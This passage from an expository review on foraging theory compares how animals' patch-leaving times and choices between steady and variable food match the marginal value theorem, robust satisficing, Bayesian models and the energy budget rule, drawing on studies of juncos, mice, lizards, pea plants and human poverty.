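The first survey appeared in 2001, alongside the simulation of foragers and predators. Nonacs listed 33 studies that tested the MVT's exact predictions, and could tell in 26 of them whether the animals mostly stayed too long, left too early or left at about the right time. Carmel and Ben-Haim reused the list in 2005. Both surveys found overstaying in 19 of 26 studies, but the two sets of 26 differed slightly, as did the two sets of 19.

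| Result compared with the MVT | Nonacs | Carmel and Ben-Haim |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed too long | 19 | 19 |
| Matched the prediction | 3 | 4 |
| Left too early | 2 | 1 |
| Too long in some patches or trials, too short in others | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 26 | 26 |
| Direction unclear | 7 | Left out |

Carmel and Ben-Haim dropped two of Nonacs's 26 studies. They considered one, of bumblebee queens that left slightly early, equivocal, and thought the other, of starlings that overstayed, had too few data. They added two studies, of pigeons and sunfish, that both found overstaying. They also moved a study of horned lizards from overstaying to agreement with the MVT, because the lizards stayed only slightly too long. That change went against their own theory. But dropping the starling study removed one that supported maximizing, since Nonacs reports that the starlings' behavior best fitted the assumption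 that they were maximizing energy for their chicks' growth.

The general pattern still holds. In Nonacs's tally, animals tended to stay longer than predicted in 19 studies and shorter in two. If they were equally likely to err in either direction, the chance of at least 19 of the 21 studies leaning toward long stays would be about 1 in 9,000. Nonacs did not check the assumptions or calculations behind the predictions, so some of the errors may be the biologists' own, but those errors would have to run mostly in one direction to produce this result.

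### What counts as overstaying

The two surveys used similar categories for different purposes. Nonacs wanted to know in which direction animals err, while Carmel and Ben-Haim wanted to know which of two theories the evidence supports. A study in which most trials fit the MVT can be good evidence about the direction of errors but poor evidence for deciding between the theories.

For example, M. H. Cassini and colleagues tested guinea pigs in 1993 in patches where the food ran down. The animals met the MVT's exact prediction in 12 trials and stayed too long in six. Nonacs reasonably counted this as overstaying, because every error was in that direction. Carmel and Ben-Haim counted it as support for robust satisficing over the MVT, and they summarized the result only as longer stays than predicted. In an earlier study of armadillos and guinea pigs by Cassini's group, the animals similarly overstayed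 in 15 of 42 trials and never left too early.

In five of R. J. Cowie's 1977 experiments on great tits, the birds' average stay was close to the prediction, and in seven it was 20–50% longer than predicted. Carmel and Ben-Haim again counted the study as support for their model. They write that all 19 studies reported significantly longer stays than the MVT predicts, though in their own table they note that one of them, on parasitoid wasps, presented no data for the claim.

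Some of the other studies don't suit the model. Two were of parasitoid wasps and one was of fruit flies, all looking for places to lay eggs. The model's survival threshold is an amount of energy, and it is hard to see what it would mean for a wasp searching for hosts.

In another four, the birds stayed too long in empty patches. Carmel and Ben-Haim use an animal's current feeding rate as its estimate for the patch it is in, and in an empty patch that rate is zero. Staying then has no robustness, whatever the animal needs, so a robust satisficer should leave at once. The model can explain these birds only if their estimate also reflects the chance that food is still hidden in the patch, and Carmel and Ben-Haim don't say how a bird would estimate that chance.

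Eighteen studies remain after excluding these seven and another that treated female dung flies as patches and the length of copulation as the stay. Twelve of the 18 found overstaying, four matched the MVT and two had mixed results. Overstaying is still the usual result, but there is less evidence for it than in the full count of 19 out of 26.

### Whether the animals needed little

Robust satisficing predicts overstaying only when the current patch is worse than average, plenty of time remains and the animal needs little energy. Carmel and Ben-Haim argue that most or all of the studies met these conditions. It was simple to check whether the patch was worse than average. As evidence that plenty of time remained, they point out that the experiments usually ran for several hours a day, and that some of the biologists left the last hour out of their analysis.

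Carmel and Ben-Haim concede that they could not measure how much food the animals needed. They inferred that the animals needed little because the laboratories kept them in benign conditions and none of the studies reported a death. But laboratories feed their animals enough to keep them alive, so the lack of deaths is weak evidence of how much an animal needed from a particular session. In the patch-leaving model, a need also counts as "little" only if it is below a specific number of joules, which depends on the energy used in travel and the yields of the patches. Carmel and Ben-Haim did not calculate that number for any of the 26 studies.

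The reported feeding conditions allow a rough comparison. In three studies, the animals had unrestricted food throughout the experiment. Sunfish and starlings overstayed in two of these, while great tits in the third left rich patches too early and poor ones too late. In four others, the experimenters held the animals at 80–90% of their normal weight, and the animals overstayed in all four. If a low requirement causes overstaying, the animals with unrestricted food should overstay more than the underweight ones. These seven studies don't support that theory, but they can't settle the question because they used different species.

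The studies that agreed with the MVT are also a problem for Carmel and Ben-Haim. In I. C. Cuthill's 1994 study, for instance, 11 of 12 starlings left when the MVT predicts. If those starlings met all three conditions, they are evidence against robust satisficing by Carmel and Ben-Haim's own test. If they didn't, the third condition must be less common in laboratories than Carmel and Ben-Haim suppose.

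More importantly, the survey can't test the "only" in their prediction, because none of its studies was designed to show whether animals with a high requirement leave on time.

### Blue jays that had already eaten

One study did vary how much food the animals needed. In 1993 A. C. Kamil and colleagues gave blue jays patches that held either one prey item or none, and measured how long the birds searched the empty ones. They searched too long, and even longer if they had been fed beforehand. Nonacs's survey includes the effect of feeding. Carmel and Ben-Haim left it out of their summary of the study, although it is probably the survey's best evidence for their view.

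An intake maximizer has no reason to behave this way, since the MVT predicts the same leaving time however much the bird has already eaten. Nonacs points out that the jays also weren't staying because they thought food was scarce elsewhere. A free meal was unlikely to make a bird expect less food elsewhere, and if it changed the bird's expectations at all, the bird should have left sooner to look for more.

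Robust satisficing does predict the result, because a bird that has eaten needs less from the session, but the prediction assumes that the bird might find food in the patch. Travel time also affected how long the jays stayed, although the rate-maximizing model predicts that it would not. A robust satisficer could respond to travel time if longer journeys used more energy.

But the optimizers can explain the fed jays equally well. In Nonacs's simulation, well-fed foragers also tended to stay longer in patches that had become safe. Kamil's jays faced no predators, but they may still have behaved as wild jays do. *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* (2023) similarly suggests that overstaying rats were balancing food against a wider range of things that matter in the wild, such as safety, effort and the chance to learn about their surroundings.

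Birds may also be less willing to fly on a full stomach. The jays' behavior is therefore evidence against any theory that ignores hunger, including the MVT, but it doesn't favor robust satisficing over its other rivals.

### Extra food that is worth less

Davidson and El Hady offer a different account of satisficing in which hunger also plays a role. Their model forager keeps an internal tally that starts at zero when it enters a patch, and it leaves when the tally reaches a set level. In one version, time without food moves the tally toward that level and finding food moves it back. The forager's running average of its intake across patches determines how soon it should leave.

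Random errors don't explain overstaying in this version of the model. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* (2026) found that leaving times varied widely in both species, as they would if chance played a part in each decision. But when Davidson and El Hady added noise to the model's tally, the average stay hardly changed. It was slightly too short, because the running average rises while the forager eats and makes other patches look better than they are.

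Animals may stay too long because they use the wrong rule for leaving. Davidson and El Hady tried a second version in which both finding food and going without it move the forager closer to leaving. This rule works well when all patches hold the same number of items. When patches varied in richness, the forager left rich ones sooner than poor ones, the opposite of what it should do, and it stayed too long on average. An animal whose ancestors lived among uniform patches might make this mistake in a laboratory with varied ones.

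Their satisficing forager, which values food less as its average intake rises, also overstays. They introduced this feature to account for overstaying that biologists had already observed, so the overstaying it produces isn't evidence for it. A better test is whether animals overstay more where food is plentiful, as the model predicts.

Four of the studies in Nonacs's survey allow a crude check, and they split evenly on whether animals overstay more in richer or poorer habitats. Downy woodpeckers wasted more time in empty patches when the habitat as a whole was richer. In Cassini's study, armadillos and guinea pigs overstayed in 10 of 21 trials in the richer environment and five of 21 in the poorer one. But pigeons overstayed more when the habitat was poor, and diving beetle larvae spent too long on each prey item only when prey were scarce.

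Carmel and Ben-Haim's model doesn't predict a difference in overstaying between rich and poor habitats. If every patch yields twice as much, the energy requirement below which an animal should overstay remains the same, as long as travel uses the same energy. Rich habitats would increase overstaying only if the animals had already met part of their requirement when they decided whether to leave.

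### Not knowing how rich a patch is

An animal can also stay too long because it can't tell a poor patch from a rich one. *Uncertainty drives deviations in normative foraging decision strategies* (Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady, 2021) derives how a forager should behave if it knows what types of patch exist but not which type it is in. Each item it finds is evidence that the patch is rich, but also leaves one fewer to find. The forager accounts for both effects using Bayes's theorem and leaves when its estimate of the current yield falls to a fixed level.

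Suppose half of all patches start with ten hidden items and half with four, and a forager finds an average of 0.1 items a minute for each item still hidden. A full rich patch then yields one item a minute, and a full poor one yields 0.4. Suppose also that the forager should leave when the yield falls to 0.25.

A forager that knew it was in a poor patch would leave after its second find, when the yield drops to 0.2, but one that doesn't know should stay, because the patch may be rich and still yielding 0.8. The longer it goes without a third find, the less likely the patch is to be rich. About 7.4 minutes after arriving, the forager puts the chance of a rich patch at only 8% and the estimated yield at 0.25, so it leaves. A forager that has had only two finds in a rich patch, through bad luck, would leave at the same moment, with eight items still there.

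Foragers stay too long in poor patches and sometimes leave rich ones too early. Kilpatrick and colleagues found that this happens mainly when patches hold few items. With many items per patch, the forager soon learns whether its patch is rich or poor, and its behavior approaches what the marginal value theorem predicts for an animal that already knows.

This forager is still an intake maximizer. It seems to make mistakes only because the observer compares it with an animal that recognizes each patch's type on arrival. The forager has no survival threshold, and it knows how common each type of patch is, so it faces risk rather than Knightian uncertainty.

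Carmel and Ben-Haim classed three studies as fitting neither model, but two of them match this pattern. R. C. Ydenberg's great tits left rich patches too early and poor ones too late, and R. L. Mellgren's rats overused bad patches and underused good ones. The parasitoid wasps at least partly match it, since they spent too long in patches with few hosts.

Uncertainty about patch type can't explain why pigeons overstayed in two studies. They stayed too long in every kind of patch, and in one of the studies they overstayed most in the better patches.

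The birds' long stays in empty patches are also harder to explain this way than they first appear. A bird that knew a patch was empty would leave immediately, so a model that predicts any stay already includes time for the bird to find out. The woodpeckers, starlings and jays stayed longer than predicted. They may have been less sure than the model assumed about how common empty patches were.

### Learning what the environment is like

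Laboratory animals and human volunteers have to learn what kinds of patch there are, how fast they run down and whether conditions have changed. Harhen and Bornstein (2023), in *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning*, propose that people overstay while they are learning this. In their model, the forager infers the structure of the environment from experience, and the less sure it is of that structure, the less weight it gives to future rewards. Uncertainty therefore makes the immediate reward from staying more attractive than it would otherwise be, because the reward from leaving comes only after a journey and depends on what the forager finds. In their experiment, people's adjustments to the richness of the environment and to how it changed were consistent with the model.

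Harhen and Bornstein's explanation resembles what Carmel and Ben-Haim say about uncertainty, but learning has a different effect in the two models. Harhen and Bornstein's forager should overstay less as it learns, whereas Carmel and Ben-Haim's robust satisficer makes the same choice if its estimates for both patches become equally more reliable.

Evidence is mixed on whether animals learn to overstay less. In one of the wasp studies, wasps spent less time in unprofitable patches as they gained experience, but the rats in the experiment on risk preferences overstayed more as each session went on. The rats may have grown tired or full, which could have hidden any effect of learning.

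An animal may also give less weight to later rewards because it is impatient, even if it knows its surroundings well. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (2019) tested rats in patches and in choices between a small reward soon and a larger one later. A single model, in which the rats gave extra weight to immediate rewards, explained their behavior in both. Earlier attempts to predict foraging from such choices had done poorly, so the result gives this explanation some support, but it doesn't show why natural selection would produce impatient rats.

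The most detailed recent experiment is by Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2025), in *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations*. Eight mice ran back and forth along a track with a spout of sugar water at each end. The longer a mouse stayed at one spout, the less often the drops came, but the spout was replenished by the time the mouse returned. Webb and colleagues varied the track's length from day to day, between one and four meters. They also varied how irregularly the drops came and how fast the supply ran down, with four different speeds.

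As the MVT predicts, the mice stayed longer when the track was long and when the supply ran down slowly. But they also overstayed, mostly on days when the supply ran down fast. Webb and colleagues then compared how closely several models predicted the actual lengths of stay.

| Model of when the mouse leaves | Typical error, regular drops (s) | Typical error, irregular drops (s) |
|---|---|---|
| After its own average stay | 4.88 | 4.92 |
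| After its usual number of drops | 6.57 | 7.03 |
| After its usual wait without a drop | 5.86 | 4.67 |
| When the MVT says, using the true rates | 4.90 | 4.85 |
| When the MVT says, using the rates the mice seemed to assume | 4.10 | 3.98 |
| When a Bayesian estimate of the current yield falls low enough | Not reported | 3.54 |

With the true rates, the MVT predicted how long the mice stayed no better than assuming that each mouse always stayed for its own average time. It predicted much better when Webb and colleagues instead used the rates that best fitted the mice's behavior. The mice acted as if they expected the supply to last longer than it did. This is more a description of the overstaying than an explanation, because the researchers chose the rates to fit the behavior.

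The Bayesian model combines a general expectation about the environment with the drops that the mouse has received in the current patch. This may explain why mice overstay on the fast days in particular. A mouse that has experienced four speeds of depletion may start each day expecting a medium speed, and would then expect too much from patches on the fastest days. By the same reasoning, it should leave too early on the slowest days, at least until it has learned what kind of day it is.

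These results fit poorly with a satisficing account. The mice overstayed most on days when the sugar water ran out quickly, even though they should have got less of it over those sessions. Davidson and El Hady's satisficing forager should do the opposite. The mice also spent less time in each patch as a session went on, and Webb and colleagues thought they might have been tired or sated. If satiety was the reason, the mice responded to it in the opposite way to Kamil's jays.

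Webb and colleagues did not test any model with a survival threshold, however, so the study can't rule one out. Their measure of travel time also left out most of the time that mice spent grooming or exploring between patches, and an intake maximizer that always loses such time should stay longer in each patch. But they report that other ways of measuring travel time gave similar results.

Animals don't always overstay, even in the laboratory. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* (2024) found overstaying in people but not in gerbils. The experimenters had warned the people that trying to find every reward would lower their score, and some still overstayed by a wide margin. Their survival didn't depend on the task, so a survival threshold probably doesn't explain their overstaying, though some may have set themselves another kind of target.

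### Doubting that there is another patch

The MVT assumes that an animal that leaves a patch will find another. An experimenter can guarantee this, but a wild animal often can't count on it. *Efficient planning and implementation of optimal foraging strategies under energetic constraints* (Guo and Hermundstad, 2026) studies a forager that knows of one patch and isn't sure there are any others nearby. It can look for others, but it must always keep enough energy to get back.

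Suppose the forager has a 1% chance of finding a patch in each meter it travels. It would find nothing on about 37% of 100-meter trips. It also has to feed before it sets out. If traveling uses energy as fast as feeding supplies it, a trip of 100 minutes each way requires 200 minutes of feeding first.

Guo and Hermundstad calculated which trips the forager should make to end up with the most energy on average. If it expects patches to be rare, it should make one long trip, which means a long wait beforehand. If it expects them to be fairly common, or expects the nearest ones to be the best, it should start with a short trip and go farther each time it finds nothing. Fruit flies that have found food also explore in progressively longer trips.

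The model doesn't directly show overstaying, because the known patch never runs down, but an observer who assumed that other patches were certain to exist might think the waiting forager was staying too long. Guo and Hermundstad expect that depletion would make other patches more attractive, so the forager should leave sooner, but would also lengthen the time it needs to store energy for the trip.

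The forager meets a survival requirement with certainty and maximizes its expected energy within that limit. This is a compromise between robust satisficing and maximizing. The forager gives up some intake to be sure of getting home, but unlike Carmel and Ben-Haim's forager, it still values extra food once it is sure.

People's decisions to leave a patch also depend on what they expect to find elsewhere. In *Control over patch encounters changes foraging behavior*, Hall-McMaster, Dayan and Schuck (2021) had volunteers collect rewards from a few sites that replenished at different speeds. When volunteers could choose which site to visit next, they left their current one while it was still yielding more than when they had no choice. An intake maximizer would do the same, because being able to choose the best site makes leaving more worthwhile. Animals that can't choose their next patch in an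 experiment may therefore stay longer than they would in the wild.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

An experimenter could tell many of these explanations apart by independently varying how much food the animal needs from the session, how much energy it uses on each journey, and how well it knows the patches. A task like the one Webb and colleagues gave their mice would need few changes for this.

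Experimenters could change the requirement by giving the animals a measured meal before the task, large on some days and small on others, and having them earn the rest of their food in the task. They could change the energy used in travel, but not the time, by having a mouse run on a stiff wheel for 20 seconds on some days and wait for 20 seconds on others. They could change what the animal knows by playing a sound that identifies rich and poor patches on some days and means nothing on others. The table gives the predicted effect of each change on overstaying, which is the time an animal stays beyond what the MVT predicts for that condition.

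| Explanation | Larger meal beforehand | More energy used per journey | Clear signals of patch quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust satisficing | More, once the requirement is low enough | More | No change if all estimates improve equally |
| Extra food worth less (Davidson and El Hady) | More, if the meal counts toward average intake | Less, because average intake falls | Little change |
| Survival among predators (Nonacs) | More | Less in rich patches | No change, since the forager already knows |
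| Unknown patch type (Kilpatrick and colleagues) | No change | No change | Disappears, as do early departures from rich patches |
| Uncertainty about the environment (Harhen and Bornstein) | No change | No change | Less |

The middle column is the most useful for testing robust satisficing against other theories in which hunger matters. In Nonacs's simulation, when travel used more energy, foragers that maximized survival left slightly more food in rich patches. The MVT predicts that they should stay longer and leave less, and robust satisficers should stay even longer than that.

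Robust satisficing also makes a more exact prediction about which combinations of energy need and travel energy should lead an animal to stay. Suppose the animal in the earlier example needs either 300 or 700 joules and uses either 50 or 100 on each journey. An intake maximizer should move in all four cases, while a robust satisficer should stay only when it needs 300 joules and uses 100 per journey. If animals also overstayed in the other three cases, Carmel and Ben-Haim would have to give up the model or change its assumptions about error.

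More than one explanation could be true of the same animal. A mouse might stay too long in poor patches because it can't recognize them, and even longer when it has eaten. Changing the three conditions separately would show how much each contributes. The experimenter would need to estimate each animal's food requirement before the trials, perhaps from the amount that keeps its weight steady, so that nobody could choose the figure afterward to fit the results.

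## When a survival threshold favors caution and when it favors gambling

Patch-leaving experiments rarely show how much food the animals needed. A simpler experiment offers an animal two food sources with the same average yield, one steady and one variable. An intake maximizer has no reason to prefer either. An animal with a survival threshold often has a reason, but which source it should prefer depends on whether it expects to reach the threshold.

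### The energy budget rule

In 1981 Stephens worked out what a small bird should do in winter if it must reach dusk with enough energy to last the night. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, go through the derivation. The bird's reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it survives if they exceed the threshold, R. Then

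probability of survival = 1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. The fraction (R − μ)/σ is the z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the requirement exceeds the mean. The lower it is, the better the bird's chances.

The table shows four feeding sites for a bird that needs 100 kilojoules.

| Mean reserves at dusk (kJ) | Standard deviation (kJ) | z-score | Probability of surviving the night |
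|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 5 | −2 | 0.977 |
| 130 | 30 | −1 | 0.841 |
| 90 | 5 | 2 | 0.023 |
| 90 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.309 |

The second site provides 20 kilojoules more than the first on average, but the bird's chance of surviving 30 independent nights is about 0.6% there, compared with about 50% at the first site. Choosing the first site gives up some average intake for safety, as Carmel and Ben-Haim would recommend. But if the bird needed more than 106 kilojoules, the second site would be safer, much as the robustness ranking of two options can reverse when the requirement rises.

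The threshold favors gambling at the last two sites, where the bird expects to fall short. It almost certainly will at the steadier site, but it has nearly a one-in-three chance of a good enough day at the more variable one.

When the foods have equal means, the z-score changes with σ at a rate of (μ − R)/σ². If the mean exceeds the requirement, this rate is positive, so more variation raises the z-score and makes death more likely. If the mean falls short, the rate is negative, and more variation makes death less likely. The energy budget rule is therefore that a forager should choose the steadier food when it expects to exceed the requirement (a positive energy budget) and the more variable food when it expects to fall short (a negative one).

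Whether the gambling bird is taking a risk depends on what "risk" means. Autzen (2023), in *The two faces of risk*, distinguishes risk as the spread of outcomes, the sense used by economists and foraging theorists, from risk as the possibility of harm. A bird that gambles when its energy budget is negative seeks risk in the first sense but avoids it in the second, because it is minimizing its chance of death.

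The rule makes the strong assumptions that the bird uses the same source all day, that starvation overnight is the only danger, and that energy beyond R is worth nothing. If the bird can choose again during the day, it should reapply the rule each time, using the reserves it then expects to have at dusk.

### The juncos

Caraco, Martindale and Whittam reported the first direct test in 1980, on yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds. The same birds preferred the steady food when they could expect to get enough for the day and the variable food when they could not. Stephens thought this might mean juncos minimize their chance of running short instead of maximizing their average intake.

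In *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, Caraco (1981) describes 84 tests on four birds of a related species. At 10°C, a junco needed about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight steady, and ate 163 of them in the first 90 minutes. Caraco withheld food for one, two or four hours and then supplied it at 120, 90 or 60 seeds an hour. In each test, a bird first made 24 visits to learn what two feeding stations offered. One always gave the same number of seeds, such as two, and the other was equally likely to give a smaller or larger number, such as zero or four. The bird then chose between them 25 times, and Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one station as a preference.

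| Energy budget | Seeds expected by dusk | Seeds needed | Tests preferring steady food | Tests preferring variable food | Tests with no clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 900 | 602 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced | 585 | 602 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Negative | 270 | 602 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

The birds switched as the rule predicts, but the stakes in these tests were too small for the reasoning behind the rule to explain the switch. A bird on the negative budget was 332 seeds short of its requirement. If it had chosen the most variable option in those tests, zero or eight seeds, at every trial until dark, its total would have had a standard deviation of only about 33 seeds. It would have needed a total ten standard deviations above the average to meet its requirement. The birds on the positive budget had almost 300 seeds to spare and were practically certain to get enough from either station.

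The juncos may have followed a rule of thumb, such as preferring variable food when losing weight, that had helped their ancestors when the gambles were larger. The seed requirement was the amount that kept a bird's weight steady, so a bird with some fat could eat less than that and still survive the night.

A reviewer of Caraco's paper pointed out that the experiments resembled a good environment that had suddenly turned bad. An animal in a permanently poor environment might do better to cut its energy use and keep choosing the steady food.

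A later experiment varied how much food yellow-eyed juncos needed by changing the temperature. Bateson (2002), in *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences*, considers it the clearest demonstration of the effect. In each trial, the birds always chose between three seeds and an even chance of none or six. They preferred the three seeds at 19°C, when that was enough to maintain their weight, and the gamble at 1°C, when it was not.

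### What the reviews found

Alejandro Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson reviewed 59 studies of 28 species in 1996. Most of the animals responded to variability, which counts against the simplest intake maximizer. Bateson later wrote that those studies strongly suggest that energy budgets affect whether animals prefer or avoid variability, but she called the support for the rule patchy. For instance, starlings that were worse at getting food from the hopper gambled more, but two experiments that directly changed how much the birds ate found no effect.

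In 2013 Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden considered only experiments that had manipulated the energy budget, and just 10 of the 35 found the predicted switch, according to *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023). Some of the failures may be the experimenters' fault. Lim and colleagues note that negative results came more often from larger species, which can usually survive a night without much food. Houston and Rosenström add that biologists may have drawn the wrong predictions from the theory by ignoring the complexity of the environments in which the animals evolved. Even so, the results are poor support for a rule that many writers treated as general.

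Lim and colleagues tried to rescue the rule by asking how much the choice matters. They subtract the bird's chance of survival with steady food from its chance with variable food of the same mean. For a bird that needs 100 kilojoules and a variable source with a standard deviation of 20, the differences are:

| Mean reserves at dusk (kJ) | Survival with steady food | Survival with variable food | Effect of gambling |
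|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.006 | +0.006 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.159 | +0.159 |
| 95 | 0 | 0.401 | +0.401 |
| 105 | 1 | 0.599 | −0.401 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.841 | −0.159 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.994 | −0.006 |

Near the threshold, a wrong choice greatly reduces an animal's chance of survival. Far from it, the two foods are almost equally safe or almost equally hopeless, so selection for the right choice is weak and animals may choose either. A lack of preference in a well-fed pigeon therefore doesn't refute this "gradual" version of the rule. Lim and colleagues cite hummingbirds that avoided variable nectar more as their expected reserves approached the threshold, and starlings that became more cautious as the temperature fell.

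That correction is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a biologist must know where the threshold is before counting any result against the theory. Small differences can also accumulate. The bird in the last row loses only 0.6% of its chance of survival by gambling for a day, but gambling every day for 30 days would give it a 17% chance of dying. Weak selection also doesn't explain why Caraco's juncos had such strong preferences when they were so far from their requirement.

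Houston and Rosenström think the order of an animal's choices would provide a better test. A bird that expects to end the day at 95 should gamble. If it wins and now expects 105, it should switch to the steady food. If it loses and expects 85, it has even more reason to gamble. So near the threshold, the rule never predicts that an animal will leave the variable food after a loss. Rats, monkeys and people often do the reverse: they return to the variable option after a good outcome and leave it after a bad one. Most experiments average over all of an animal's choices, which hides this pattern.

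### When breeding takes more than surviving

A bird may need one amount of energy to survive and a larger amount to breed. Houston and Rosenström give an example in which survival alone is worth 5 and survival with reproduction is worth 7. In the table below, the bird needs 100 kilojoules to survive and 140 to breed as well. It can choose a steady amount, a moderate gamble that adds or subtracts 20 kilojoules with equal probability, or a large one that adds or subtracts 50. The entries are average values, with death counted as 0.

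| Mean reserves (kJ) | Steady | Moderate gamble | Large gamble | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Large gamble |
| 105 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Steady |
| 125 | 5 | 6 | 3.5 | Moderate gamble |
| 145 | 7 | 6 | 3.5 | Steady |

At 125, the steady food keeps the bird alive but never lets it breed. The moderate gamble leaves it with 105 or 145, so it survives either way and breeds half the time. The large gamble kills it half the time, and the chance to breed doesn't make up for that risk. Wild rufous hummingbirds offered three kinds of artificial flower preferred the one with intermediate variability, which T. A. Hurly explained with a model of this type.

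The possibility of breeding can make gambling worthwhile for an animal in no danger of starving. Autzen describes a 1991 model by McNamara, Merad and Houston in which foragers can reproduce once their reserves are high enough, but may die of disease or predation as well as starvation. When food is adequate on average, a forager with low reserves should avoid variability, but one with high reserves should seek it, especially in a dangerous environment, because disease or predation may kill it before steady feeding brings it to the breeding level.

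Other dangers favor caution even when an animal's energy budget is negative. A bird that can also starve during the day may have to avoid risk in the morning and gamble only as dusk approaches. Lim and colleagues use this to explain why some animals avoid variable food when the energy budget rule predicts they should choose it. But with enough such additions, some version of the theory will fit almost any preference, so testing these models requires independent evidence about the animal's breeding condition and the ways it can die.

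### Weber's law and learning

Kacelnik and El Mouden argue that animals' responses to variability are a side effect of how they perceive and remember amounts, and have no adaptive value of their own. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference an animal can detect between two amounts is proportional to their size. Scalar utility theory applies this to memory by assuming that an animal remembers larger amounts less precisely.

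An animal can choose between a food source that always gives five units and one that gives three or seven. If errors in memory have a standard deviation of 30% of the amount, its memories of three are more tightly bunched than its memories of seven. In one version of the theory, the animal recalls a single past reward from each source and picks the source whose reward seems larger, so it would choose the steady source about 55% of the time. In another version, it compares the most common remembered amount from each source. Memories of the variable source have their highest peak at three, so that source seems to be worth three and the animal prefers the steady one.

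The theory's main attraction is that it also applies to delays. Bateson reports that animals usually avoid variable amounts of food but almost always prefer variable delays before food. A shorter delay is better, so the same bunching of memories around the smaller value makes the variable option look good. The energy budget rule doesn't obviously explain this difference.

For amounts, though, scalar utility theory has done no better than its rival. When a variable source gives two equally likely amounts and has the same mean as the steady one, the theory always predicts a preference for the steady source. Houston and Rosenström list 15 studies that found the opposite, in animals including pigeons, rats, monkeys and people. Lim and colleagues count only 8 of Kacelnik and El Mouden's 35 studies as showing that animals consistently avoid variability, as the theory predicts. They also object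 that an animal comparing typical memories of each source would choose a steady five units over an even chance of four or eight, which averages six. Selection should work against this habit unless it benefits the animal in some other way.

Learning can also make an animal that only wants the highest average intake seem cautious about variability. For example, one source might always give three seeds, while another gives none or six with equal probability. The animal starts at the variable source and leaves for the steady one if its average so far drops below three. It then learns nothing more about the variable source, so it never returns. About 85% of such animals would leave within 25 visits, and eventually all would. Experiments that make animals sample both sources, as Caraco's did, reduce this effect but may not remove it, because an animal that gives more weight to recent rewards will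 still be influenced by their order.

Some writers argue more simply from perception. They say that six seeds seem less than twice as good as three, so an even chance of six or none must seem worse than three for certain. Houston and Rosenström reply that this assumes the animal averages its perceptions. An evolutionary model does not require that assumption, because it averages over individuals that survive and reproduce.

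Lim and colleagues also think Kacelnik and El Mouden set up a false choice, because explaining the mechanism behind a behavior is compatible with explaining why selection favored it. Sharoni Shafir combined the two kinds of explanation in 2000. Shafir proposed that an animal's energy budget determines which food it prefers, and that the strength of the preference depends on how well the animal can tell the foods apart, which depends on their variability relative to the mean. Bateson similarly argues that biologists need both.

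This is right in general, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A mechanism that makes animals avoid variable amounts whatever their reserves conflicts with a rule under which they should switch depending on their reserves. Only experiments on both hungry and well-fed animals can show which account is right, and the results so far fit neither well.

### Lizards, rats and pea plants

Banerjee and Thaker (2025), in *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, gave 46 Indian rock lizards a choice between a dish that always held two mealworms and one that was equally likely to hold none or four. Lizards that could feed every day chose the steady dish more often, an average of 9.9 times against 7.3. Lizards that could feed only every third day chose the variable dish more often, an average of 10 times against 7.5. The rule predicts a switch in this direction, although each group chose its preferred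 dish only about 57% of the time.

The hungry lizards may not have been near a survival threshold. Banerjee and Thaker did not measure the lizards' energy budgets. Both groups ate about the same number of mealworms, and the hungry lizards had to live on them for three times as long, but the groups' average weight changes did not differ significantly. The result is good evidence that hunger affects the preference, but weaker evidence that the preference exists to prevent starvation.

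*Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* compared standard food patches with risky ones, which delivered food half as often but gave two pellets at a time. When travel between patches took 5 seconds, the four rats spent less time in risky patches than in standard ones. When it took 30 seconds and the rats earned less, they spent equal time in both. This greater tolerance of risk when food was scarce is a shift in the direction the energy budget rule predicts, although the paper calls the result contrary to the rule. The rats never preferred the risky patches. They also got extra food outside the task, so they were in no danger of starving.

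Even plants can seem to follow the energy budget rule. Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016) divided the roots of pea plants between two pots, one with a constant supply of nutrients and one with a variable supply that had the same average. The plants grew more root in the variable pot when nutrients were scarce and more in the constant pot when nutrients were plentiful. They argued that this followed from the rule.

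Houston and Rosenström accept that the plants responded to variability but not that the rule explains why. In the bird model, only the total matters, so a bird that eats 20 kilojoules and then 80 ends up in the same condition as one that eats 80 and then 20. But a plant that gets plenty of nutrients early grows more roots, which change what it can absorb later, so two plants with the same total can end up in different conditions. Dener and colleagues had estimated the benefit of nutrients from plants grown at constant levels, which doesn't show how a plant would do when levels change. The peas' behavior might still be adaptive, but biologists would need a model of growth to show it.

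### The desperation threshold in people

Social scientists disagree about whether poverty makes people more or less willing to take financial risks. In *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026) argue that it does both, because people have basic needs that must be met in full. In *The desperation threshold*, Du Buisson de Courson (2026) points out that a tenant who pays 90% of the rent can still be evicted. People who can just cover their needs should therefore be especially careful, while people who can't should gamble, since losing a little more hardly makes things worse. A welfare system that guarantees a minimum also makes the poorest people more willing to take risks, because it limits how much worse things can get.

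Someone short of the rent may have to choose between a guaranteed sum and a 50% chance of €800. If they are €200 short, they should take a guaranteed €300. If they are €600 short, they should gamble, even if the guaranteed sum is €500, which is €100 more than the gamble is worth on average.

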